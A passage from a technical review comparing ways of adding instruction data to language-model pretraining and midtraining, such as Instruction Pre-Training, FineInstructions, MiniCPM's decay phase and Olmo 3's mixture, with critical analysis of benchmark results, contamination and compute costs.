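| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 57.5 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 44.6 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.8 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| OBQA (science with common sense) | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 33.4 |
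| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 25.4 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
| Average | 45.1 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 49.7 |

Instruction Pre-Training raised the average by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. Mixing in only existing task data lowered the average, because the BoolQ score fell by almost 11 points. BoolQ is a poor guide because about 62 per cent of its correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered yes would match the best score in the table. Without BoolQ, existing task data added 0.5 points to the smaller model's average and Instruction Pre-Training added 1.1, so the new pairs probably helped a little. Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, which offers four choices per question. None of these models did much better, so the MMLU scores cannot show which kind of pretraining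 taught more.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that their 500-million-parameter model scored 46.6, close to the 47.1 of Pythia-1B, an open model with twice as many parameters and three times as much training text. But their model trained on web text alone already scored 45.1, level with BLOOM 1.1B, which had trained on 341 billion tokens, so most of that efficiency has little to do with instructions.

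The result most relevant to choosing when to introduce instruction data came from later fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both 500-million-parameter models on a large collection of FLAN-style tasks and tracked their MMLU scores during training. The model with Instruction Pre-Training soon pulled ahead and kept improving, which suggests that early instruction data can make later instruction data more effective. They attribute this to the similarity between the tasks in the two stages. That explanation is plausible, since the synthesizer had learned from academic datasets much like those in the fine-tuning collection, but it also means the benefit may not extend to fine-tuning on different tasks. The experiment used one small model size and one benchmark, and it did not test whether the model became a better assistant.

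### Adapting Llama 3 to medicine and finance

In a second set of experiments, Cheng and colleagues continued pretraining a finished base model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, for about a billion tokens on medical abstracts or financial news. This time the synthesizer converted every document, in three rounds. The ordinary and converted versions used the same number of tokens, and both included general instruction data. Each score below is an average over five tests.

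| Model | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| 8B, general instructions alone | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| 8B, ordinary continued pretraining | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| 8B, pairs written for one document at a time | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| 8B, Instruction Pre-Training | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 63.9 | 71.9 |

The adapted 8B model scored higher than the 70B model in finance and came within 2.6 points of it in biomedicine. It also beat ordinary continued pretraining by almost 3 points in both fields. However, training on general instructions with no medical or financial text did at least as well as ordinary continued pretraining, so these tests detected no benefit from raw text in either field. Pairs written for one document at a time didn't help either. Scores improved only when the training text chained several documents together. Seven of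 the ten tests put solved examples in the prompt, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format.

Most of the finance gain comes from a single test, ConvFinQA, on which Instruction Pre-Training scored 74.6, compared with 62.9 for ordinary continued pretraining. The data that Cheng and colleagues used to train the synthesizer included ConvFinQA and one of the five medical tests, PubMedQA. Without those two tests, the advantage shrinks to 0.4 points in finance but stays at 2.8 in biomedicine, so the medical result is sounder. However, both kinds of further training lowered the score on questions from the US medical licensing exam, from 40.6 for the original 8B model to 35.5 after ordinary continued pretraining and 38.0 after Instruction Pre-Training.

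### Replacing the page altogether

Instruction Pre-Training keeps the web page and adds to it. In *FineInstructions* (January 2026), Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch instead pretrain only on instructions and answers taken from the page. They wanted the instructions to resemble what people really ask, so they began with about 21.5 million queries from search engines, forums, chat logs and existing instruction datasets, then removed those that were harmful or overlapped with common benchmarks.

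A 1-billion-parameter model then turned the queries into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with blanks labeled with what belonged there. One template is a question about the effects of "a medical or psychological condition". The model wrote a short description of the kind of document that could answer each template.

To match templates to pages, the pipeline uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned it to place a page close to the descriptions of templates it can answer. A single list for a long page would blur its subjects together, so the model makes six, one for the whole page and five for different regions. In a page of T tokens, the token at position t counts towards region k with a weight proportional to

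exp( −½ · ( (t − kT/6) / (0.05T) )² ),  k = 1, …, 5

In a page of 600 tokens, the five regions are centred on tokens 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. A token 30 places from a centre has 61 per cent of the weight of the central token, and a token 100 places away has less than 0.5 per cent. Each region can therefore match different templates. In the finished dataset, the position of the region that matched a template had a correlation of 0.99 with the position of the answer in the page.

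A model with 3 billion parameters fills in the blanks and finds an answer in the page. At least 80 per cent of the answer must be copied from the page, but the model may add a few words or rephrase slightly to make the text read as a reply. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a copied passage, and a program fills in the middle. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters then scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 4.

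The pipeline tries six templates on each page and keeps about three pairs on average, because the pairs together cannot use more tokens than the page. From a 300-billion-token corpus, it produced about 1.08 billion pairs using 4.3 million templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09 per cent of the pairs, so the wording is varied, but the tasks vary less. Roughly half of the pairs come from a collection of search-engine questions. Only about 6 per cent involve producing a piece of work, such as a critique, and mathematics and code together make up less than 1 per cent.

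### One message through both methods

Patel and colleagues publish an example based on a message to a mailing list for insulin pump users. Jill, who has diabetes, quotes another member's warning that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to decay and lost teeth. She replies that a full examination found only one cavity and no gum disease, and that flossing after every meal is a low priority. The message ends with an advertisement for an auction site and instructions for leaving the list.

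The FineInstructions column below describes the published result. The questions in the other column are illustrations in the style of Instruction Pre-Training.

| | Instruction Pre-Training | FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Text kept from the message | All of it, including the advertisement | The warning about diabetes and teeth |
| Question | Does Jill have gum disease? Why did the dentist recommend more flossing? | What effects does diabetes have? |
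| Answer | No. Jill had a cavity in an area that flossing can reach. | It often comes with gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to decay and loss of teeth. |
| Makes sense without the message | No | Yes |

The two formats train different skills. Instruction Pre-Training puts the source text before the question, so the model can predict the answer by looking back at the text, which trains reading comprehension. FineInstructions puts nothing before the question, so the model can predict the answer only if its parameters already hold the fact. A chatbot needs this kind of recall when a user asks a question without pasting in a document.

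FineInstructions also excludes the advertisement from training, but it loses Jill's side of the exchange. It turns one list member's claim into a plain statement about diabetes and keeps the original misspellings. Copying from the page keeps the 3-billion-parameter model from inventing much, but the model can still repeat the page's mistakes. The judge checks whether an answer fits the question and comes from the page, but not whether the page is right.

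### Results against other rewriting methods

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on two corpora to compare FineInstructions with several older ways of rewriting the same pages. On Cheng and colleagues' corpus of 23 billion tokens, they compared it with the original pages and the published Instruction Pre-Training version. The larger corpus, of about 300 billion tokens, came from *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a dataset for which Nvidia used a language model to rewrite web pages in five ways. One prompt asks for varied questions with answers, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and comparison questions. Another follows an earlier project, WRAP, and asks for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. Patel and colleagues tested these two kinds of rewriting separately, as well as the full Nemotron-CC mixture.

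| Pretraining data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | FineInstructions' win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23-billion-token corpus** | | | | |
| Original pages | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | – |
| **300-billion-token corpus** | | | | |
| Original pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
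| WRAP paraphrases | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Full Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

MixEval collects questions from existing benchmarks, and a language model grades the written answers against reference answers. MT-Bench-101 and AlpacaEval use open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. FineInstructions scored highest on every measure, with a large lead on MixEval. Paraphrasing helped little, which suggests that cleaner prose alone does not explain the gain.

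Within each corpus, every method used the same number of training tokens. Models made four passes over the smaller corpus and one over the larger. Filtering with the judge model made less difference than the rewriting. On the larger corpus, the model trained on filtered data won 61 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons with the model trained on unfiltered data, but on the smaller corpus it won only 46.5 per cent.

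### Whether the gain survives instruction tuning

No model in these comparisons received instruction tuning after pretraining. The ordinary model had to answer questions after being trained only to continue web pages, while FineInstructions trained the other model only on answering. Developers would normally fine-tune the ordinary model before using it as an assistant, and LIMA and Response Tuning showed that this can take very little data. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain would remain after instruction tuning.

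Patel and colleagues reply that the rival rewriting methods also turn pages into questions and answers, so the advantage over them must come from better instructions. They also inspected the answers and found few badly malformed ones. The first argument is fair for the question-and-answer baseline, which FineInstructions beat by 5.9 points on MixEval, but weaker for WRAP, whose output is ordinary prose. Even the question-and-answer baselines keep the page before the questions, so models trained on them had no practice in answering without it.

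The results for other model sizes suggest that the form of the answers explains a good deal of FineInstructions' advantage. On the 300-billion-token corpus, a FineInstructions model with only 300 million parameters scored 31.9 on MixEval, almost as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion (33.0). A model that small is unlikely to contain nearly as much knowledge as one more than twenty times its size. A FineInstructions model with 1.8 billion parameters, six times as many, scored only 1.1 points higher than the small one. At 7 billion, FineInstructions still led the ordinary model on MixEval by 9.6 points, but on MT-Bench-101 it scored 4.3 and the ordinary model 4.4.

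The individual tests within MixEval show the same pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters on the larger corpus, FineInstructions scored 20.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, against 20.4 for ordinary pretraining and 23.0 for the question-and-answer data. The large gains were on MMLU, from 28.0 to 45.2, and on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, from 13.6 to 38.0. The ordinary model may have had some of the knowledge needed for that MMLU score but been unable to express it as an answer, which a short round of SFT could have revealed.

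The choice of tests also favours FineInstructions. Many standard benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to short answers such as "B". Patel and colleagues explain that their models tend to write long answers and give short ones low probability, so they used tests that grade written responses. They concede that ordinary pretraining probably does better on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts plain text. Their tests suit a model that will answer users directly, but a developer who wants a general base model for many kinds of later training would also need to know what the model loses compared with ordinary pretraining.

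*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests models by asking them to complete a text, so they get no credit for sounding like a chatbot. These were again base models, with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 21 billion tokens. For each prompt, half the training text was rewritten and half was original web text. The Nemotron-CC question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58, against 13.77 for the best filtered web text, while paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems with worked solutions did best, at 15.31. Questions and answers therefore seem to help even when the test does not use a chat format, but the gain is much smaller than on MixEval.

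*It's All Training* (2026) adds the missing fine-tuning stage to the ordinary models. It compares models with 600 million parameters pretrained on either web text or SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus of questions, reasoning and answers built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Only the two web models were then fine-tuned, on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, and a gain that large is unlikely to come from format alone.

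However, the comparison changed more than the training stage. Models trained on a frontier model's output generated the SYNTH data, so the student also received some information from stronger models. The corpus included multiple-choice exercises, and the web models still scored at chance on MMLU after fine-tuning, which makes them weak baselines. Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite ranking on their text-completion benchmarks, where SYNTH scored 10.03 and filtered web text scored 13.77. Which corpus scores higher can therefore depend on the test format.

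FineInstructions lacks a control in which every model is fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which takes little compute for models of this size. *DAiSy* (2026), which studies a method for choosing web text during pretraining, fine-tuned each of its 720-million-parameter models this way for up to five passes. Its models still led a baseline that sampled web text uniformly by 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. Against a strong filtered dataset, the best versions led by only 0.39 and 0.80 per cent. Although the method does not involve writing instructions, the result shows that the size of an advantage that remains after fine-tuning can depend heavily on the baseline.

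### Mixture, language and type of task

In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) took four base models with 1.2 to 1.8 billion parameters and trained them further on different mixtures of raw text and instruction data in English and Japanese. They call this instruction pre-training, but it starts from a finished base model, so it is closer to midtraining. The instruction pool held 130 million examples, or more than 90 billion tokens. They then ran the same SFT on each resulting model with three different random seeds.

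Scores on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, rose with the share of instruction data, both before and after SFT. Most of the improvement came as the share rose from 0 to 20 per cent, and scores levelled off at about 80 per cent. After SFT, models with a balanced mixture of tasks scored 4.65 out of 10 on the English coding questions and 4.29 on mathematics, compared with 2.82 and 2.25 for models trained only on raw text before SFT.

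This still does not show that instruction data works better when it comes earlier. The runs lasted 25,000 steps, or between 105 and 210 billion tokens depending on the base model. At 80 per cent instruction data, a model had trained on at least 84 billion tokens of it before SFT began, while the SFT set held about 0.4 billion response tokens. Kodama and Oda matched the total number of tokens in the earlier stage, but the better models had received far more instruction data overall. The results support using much more instruction data, but they do not show whether a very long SFT stage would do as well.

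Japanese instruction data improved Japanese scores in all four models. It also seemed to help English, since models that received instructions in both languages scored 0.33 to 0.65 points higher on the English test than models that received only English instructions. Kodama and Oda attribute this to transfer between languages, but variety could also explain it. Leaving out Japanese removes about 40 per cent of the instruction pool, so a run of fixed length repeats the rest more often. But with only Japanese instructions, English reasoning scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. As the Japanese share approached 100 per cent, overall English test scores also fell in the English-centred models, but barely fell in a model pretrained on equal amounts of both languages.

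A mixture with half its instruction data devoted to reasoning beat an even split across task types in seven of eight comparisons, four of them statistically significant. Training on a single type usually lowered the overall score. With the even split, later SFT raised the English coding score by 17 per cent, mathematics by 24 per cent and reasoning by 26 per cent. Kodama and Oda conclude that the earlier stage largely settles coding ability, while mathematics and reasoning keep improving during SFT. When they left a type of task out of the earlier stage, SFT did not fully make up for it.

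Kodama and Oda's results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, need caution because the instruction pool included its training questions. Such data can inflate benchmark scores without a matching gain in general ability. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model, which did better than the small one, but they used only one mixture, with about 60 per cent instruction data, so the run cannot show whether the best share of instruction data changes with model size.

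### What synthesis costs

Comparisons that match the number of training tokens leave out the computing used to synthesize the instructions. Cheng and colleagues' synthesizer took about a day to process a billion tokens of raw text on one A100, a common data-centre processor. At that rate, converting their 20 billion tokens would take about 20 processor-days, and training the synthesizer took another 8. Pretraining the 500-million-parameter model took 40 processor-days. The ordinary model could have used the roughly 28 processor-days spent on synthesis to train on about 70 per cent more web text, but no experiment shows whether that would have closed the 1.5-point gap.

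The computation needed for synthesis matters less when the model being trained is larger. Running a model takes a third as many operations per parameter as training it. A synthesizer with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 14 billion operations per token, while training on that token takes 3 billion operations for a 500-million-parameter model and 48 billion for an 8-billion-parameter one. Developers can also reuse the finished corpus for many training runs.

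Small models may be enough to rewrite web text. When Niklaus and colleagues had models of different sizes rewrite pages as mathematical problems, the version from a 1-billion-parameter model scored 15.31 and the one from a 27-billion-parameter model scored 14.76. The benefit of a larger rewriting model also levelled off when the model trained on the text had 6.2 billion parameters. A more complicated rewriting prompt worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model, so the smallest adequate size depends on the task. Their final dataset, of 486 billion tokens, cost up to 30 times less to generate than earlier ones.

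### What the writers pass on

All these methods depend on models that have already learned to follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues came closest to avoiding this, since they started from a base model and taught it with existing datasets. For FineInstructions, the examples that taught the smaller models in the pipeline came from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already completed the usual pretraining and post-training. A model pretrained on the resulting instructions can also inherit its teacher's mistakes and habits.

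Repeated training on model-written text can also narrow what a model produces, a problem called model collapse. The 80 per cent rule in FineInstructions guards against this by keeping most of the wording human. *Mimir* (2026), the report on a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, describes another precaution, taking instructions from the structure that documents already have, for example by using a book's description as the basis for a summarisation task. The model's developers also check existing instruction datasets and repair or discard flawed answers. Good data can still run short, and Mimir's training went through about 519 million tokens of Danish instruction and knowledge data 30 times.

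A subtler risk comes from using only questions that have answers. FineInstructions keeps a question only if the page can answer it, so the model rarely sees a case where the right response is to admit ignorance. Because such data might teach a model always to answer, SYNTH includes a refusal, a correction or a hedge in the responses to 20 per cent of its factual questions. When asked about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were missing from its training data, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer for 67 per cent. The precision of the facts it did offer fell from 82 to 62 per cent. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7 per cent of the time and kept a precision of 81 per cent, because its much broader training data had covered more of the subjects.

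## Instruction data in midtraining

Midtraining is short enough that existing fine-tuning datasets can make up a useful share of it. Six billion tokens of instruction data make up 6 per cent of Olmo 3's midtraining, but would be about 0.1 per cent of its pretraining. Developers therefore don't have to generate new instructions from millions of web pages for midtraining.

### MiniCPM's decay phase

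An early published example is MiniCPM, a pair of models with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters. *Zamba* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter model, credits MiniCPM's developers with the first detailed public account of such a two-phase schedule, although others may have used one without disclosing it. MiniCPM's developers first trained on about a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Then, as they lowered the rate, they mixed SFT data, including conversations, programming problems and school questions, into the ordinary text. *MiniCPM* (2024) gives two reasons for adding this data only during the learning-rate decay. The loss falls fastest then, so the data should have more effect, and a small dataset introduced earlier would repeat throughout a long run.

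All the scores below come from after the final SFT stage.

| Model | Decay phase | SFT tokens | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | Pretraining text only | 4 billion | 40.0 | 44.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 2.4B | With SFT data | 4 billion | 52.6 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| 1.2B | Pretraining text only | 6 billion | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.2B | Pretraining text only | 12 billion | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
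| 1.2B | With SFT data | 6 billion | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 | 44.5 |

Doubling the SFT stage of the smaller model had almost no effect, while changing the decay phase raised most scores. The developers conclude that training for particular abilities should begin in the decay phase. However, the new decay mixture also included high-quality unlabelled text that the control lacked, so the gain may not come from the SFT data. The learning rate may also explain why the extra SFT had so little effect. MiniCPM's final recipe ran SFT at the low rate reached at the end of the decay phase, and if the test runs did the same, the extra tokens could change the model only slightly. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether the decay phase included instruction data.

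MiniCPM still needed a separate SFT stage of about 6 billion tokens, so the early data supplemented fine-tuning and did not replace it.

### What went into Olmo 3's mixture

Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, called Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, offers a more detailed case.

| Kind of text | Billion tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | The best pages from the pretraining pool, and a new crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites |
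| Code | 20.0 | Programs selected for educational value, and Python rewritten by a language model |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | Synthetic problems, solutions and explanations |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Exercises that language models wrote from Reddit threads, Wikipedia and other web pages |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 | Long solutions written by other models |
| Instruction data | 6.1 | 5.0 from FLAN and 1.1 from Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's earlier fine-tuning dataset |
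| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 | A filtered part of the pretraining collection |

The team chose these sources through short trial runs called microanneals. In a typical trial, it trained a pretrained checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 trials and kept five. It then tested promising sources together in full 100-billion-token runs, because data that helps alone may not help in combination. It also ran a quick round of SFT on the resulting models. Between the first and fifth versions of the mixture, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 for the base model and from 35.2 to 37.3 after SFT.

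Changing the proportions of the data can improve some skills and weaken others. One experimental mixture had more web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The model trained on it scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, and was no better at answering questions in its own words. The opposite mixture, with no instruction or question-and-answer data, raised the mathematics score to 60.8 but lowered the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions from 77.4 to 69.6.

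### Testing the instruction and reasoning data

To test whether the mixture should include instruction data and worked reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues removed both from its third version while keeping the total at 100 billion tokens.

| Base-model score | Without instructions or reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific multiple choice | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 74.0 | 75.7 |
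| Written answers to questions | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 |

Every score improved, and this is a fairer test than MiniCPM's because the total tokens matched. But it can't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the reasoning data, which probably explains most of the gain in mathematics. In a smaller trial, two new reasoning datasets raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. The larger comparison also covers only base models, although the main purpose of adding this data was to prepare the model for post-training.

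Contamination may account for some of the rest. The Olmo team found complete validation or test sets in its midtraining sources, and much of the contamination came from FLAN and other existing datasets. The team did not remove this material until the fifth version of the mixture, so the test above used data that still contained it. In a separate comparison of cleaned and uncleaned data, cleaning substantially lowered scores on several benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Some of that decline may come from losing legitimate practice, because the team also removed benchmark training questions. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after cleaning. The leaked questions were in a different format from the test, which may explain why they hadn't helped.

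The format of instruction data can also cause trouble. The special tokens in chat templates are new to a model that has only been pretrained. When the team included them in a midtraining trial, the model began to produce them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring program failed to find the answers, since the model scored 46.0 when the same template was written in ordinary text. The team therefore separated messages with blank lines and left the special tokens for SFT.

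### Post-training with Dolci

Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, has separate sets for each stage and kind of model. In the SFT set for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 42 per cent of the examples are mathematics and science, 30 per cent are code, 19 per cent are chat and exact instruction following, and 4 per cent (86,000 examples) concern safety. Many problems appear up to 16 times with different solutions. The reasoning comes mainly from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team checked much of the code and instruction data automatically before using it.

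The DPO pairs came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model on these pairs raised its average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered it to 64.5. The RLVR prompts include about 30,000 in mathematics, 30,000 in exact instruction following, 23,000 in code and 21,000 in general chat.

The team also tested whether to keep DPO before reinforcement learning. On a group of benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, and 74.1 after SFT, DPO, and RLVR. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the starting point for reinforcement learning matters even after extensive SFT.

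### Nemotron 3 and other recent recipes

Nvidia includes SFT-style examples in pretraining itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of which are active for each token. The model's 25 trillion pretraining tokens included code, mathematics and science problems with answers generated by other models.

One new Nvidia dataset holds 4.3 million difficult science questions with worked reasoning, about 31.7 billion tokens in all. A large Qwen model wrote each question from a passage, so that it made sense on its own, and then answered it without access to the passage. The finished examples leave out the passage, as FineInstructions leaves out its source pages. If each example was used once, the dataset made up only 0.13 per cent of the pretraining data for the model trained on it. Nvidia also made about 8 billion tokens of science text followed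 by short questions and answers, which is closer to Instruction Pre-Training.

Nvidia changed the mixture after 94 per cent of pretraining to favour higher-quality sources. The learning rate had been falling since 80 per cent, so the change came 3.5 trillion tokens into a 5-trillion-token decay. Two larger models kept the SFT-style data but changed the mixture earlier, at 80 per cent in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and about 75 per cent in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia cites earlier research on the benefits of reasoning data in pretraining as its reason for including it. The finished models perform well, but their results don't show how much this data contributed.

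Nano's later SFT used a chat template and put more emphasis on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. The stage ran for 13,000 training steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, for a total of up to 210 billion tokens. That is about twice as many tokens as in Olmo 3's midtraining, so the name of a stage doesn't reliably indicate its size. Nvidia followed SFT with RLVR, then RLHF, then more RLVR.

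### A controlled study of midtraining

Production recipes change many things at once, but Liu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each model from scratch for 128 billion tokens on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Partway through, they replaced some of the C4 text with one of five specialised datasets, while a control model continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on four small datasets, using five random seeds for each.

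The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model. The last four columns show how midtraining changed the loss on each fine-tuning task, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Midtraining data | Share | Start (billion tokens) | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Starcoder) | 20% | 13 | −0.286 | −0.015 | −0.001 | +0.015 |
| Mathematics | 12% | 42 | 0.000 | −0.091 | −0.006 | +0.018 |
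| Instructions (FLAN) | 5% | 84 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Knowledge and dialogue | 20% | 84 | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| High-quality web pages | 20% | 84 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Midtraining on code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, equivalent to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct token from about 11 to 15 per cent. Midtraining on mathematics helped with mathematics, and almost nothing else made a difference. FLAN had little effect on any of the four tasks, even on LIMA's general instructions.

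### Proximity advantage

Liu and colleagues describe midtraining as a bridge that shortens the distance fine-tuning has to cover, as a mixture of web text and code does for Python. To measure this, they define the proximity advantage of a midtraining mixture M for a fine-tuning dataset T:

PA(M → T) = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T)

In words, it is how much more closely the mixture resembles the fine-tuning data than C4 does. The proximity score depends only on which tokens appear and how often:

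prox = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × JS

The cosine term compares the two datasets' token frequencies. Jaccard is the number of distinct tokens found in both datasets divided by the number found in either. JS is a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. As a hypothetical example, if C4 has a proximity of 0.50 to a Python dataset and a mixture with code has 0.65, the mixture's proximity advantage is 0.15.

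Across pairs of midtraining and fine-tuning data, a larger advantage correlated with a larger improvement, with r = 0.869 for the 70-million-parameter model and weaker correlations for larger ones. Five mixtures and four tasks give only 20 pairs, so a few strong cases, such as code followed by Python, may account for much of the correlation. The score also doesn't reflect word order or meaning, so it can show that a text contains code but can't directly show whether the text teaches a model to follow instructions.

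Liu and colleagues switched some models completely to code to test whether midtraining only on the target domain works best, as proximity advantage alone would suggest. The 160-million-parameter model ended with a Python loss of 2.219, better than the control's 2.314 but worse than the 2.134 of the model trained on 20 per cent code. After fine-tuning, it also had a higher loss on web text than either of the other two models. This supports the idea that the best midtraining data lies between the pretraining text and the target. However, the complete switch came at 83 billion tokens and the 20 per cent mixture began at 13 billion, so the models differed in the timing of the change as well as the share of code.

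### Why FLAN may have done so little

The comparison between code and FLAN is less fair than it looks because, at the shares and starting points in the table, the code model saw about 23 billion tokens of code, while the FLAN model saw only about 2 billion tokens of instructions. Liu and colleagues chose the starting points to avoid repeating data, and FLAN was the smallest dataset. Because 95 per cent of the FLAN mixture was C4, FLAN's proximity advantage could hardly be large for any task.

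The learning rate had also fallen by the time FLAN was added. It followed a cosine schedule, rising during the first tenth of training and then declining almost to zero, so it was near its peak when code was added but only about a third of the peak when FLAN was. Another limitation is that the tests measured loss, and loss on LIMA's long prose answers may be a poor measure of whether a model does what a user asks. Kodama and Oda found much larger benefits on a chat benchmark when instructions made up most of a long training stage before SFT. The FLAN result is therefore evidence that adding a small amount of academic task data late in training helps little, but it is weak evidence about instruction data in general.

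### Start time and share

To study timing, Liu and colleagues trained the two smallest models with 10 to 80 per cent code, starting at different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens. Starting early with 80 per cent code gave the lowest Python loss, but when the start was delayed to 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent did much worse than 10 per cent. A larger share did not make up for a later start, since 10 per cent from 42 billion tokens beat 20 per cent from 63 billion, which beat 30 per cent from 84 billion.

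They suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining continues. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the learning rate at 105 billion tokens was only about a tenth of its peak. That would explain why late data had less effect, but not why the mixture with more code led to worse results on code when both mixtures started at the same late point. An abrupt change of data may also do some harm. Developers who reset the learning rate for midtraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, may see a different pattern.

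The right share of worked reasoning is just as uncertain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a one-layer network on single facts and on chains of reasoning that used only some of those facts. The network then had to use the remaining facts in new chains. A mixture worked better than either kind alone, and longer chains generally called for a larger share of single facts. This was an artificial task for a tiny network, but it suggests one reason to keep ordinary text in the mixture. Long solutions use many tokens and may cover only a small part of what a model needs to know.

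### Reusing a pretraining run

The practical argument for midtraining is strongest when developers expect to change the recipe. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 40,700 processor-days, while its two midtraining runs, including merging and evaluation, took about 1,500. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, pretraining cost nearly $2 million and midtraining about $74,000. Trials to choose a data mixture add to the midtraining cost, but each can start from an existing checkpoint.

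Other developers now work in a similar way. For Steerling-8B, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports four trials, each of which trained the same checkpoint on a different mixture of 10 billion tokens. The checkpoint had been pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the four trials used together. Three mixtures improved the model substantially, but one made only of code did not. The developers then trained on 150 billion tokens of their preferred mixture. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes trials on smaller models in which half the text comes from the previous large run and half from a new source. Beam's developers also use sudden jumps in the loss to find faulty data. Such tests take more compute with a single-stage recipe. In *It's All Training*, adding reasoning to the corpus raised the average on open-ended tests from 22.0 to 24.3, but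 measuring this gain required training a second model without the reasoning data.

The Olmo team used the same midtrained base for a reasoning model, a model that answers directly, and a set of models trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, so the choices made in midtraining affect all of them. Prompts from Tülu 3 reappear in Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, and FLAN reappears in the DPO data, so post-training partly repeats material the base model has already seen.

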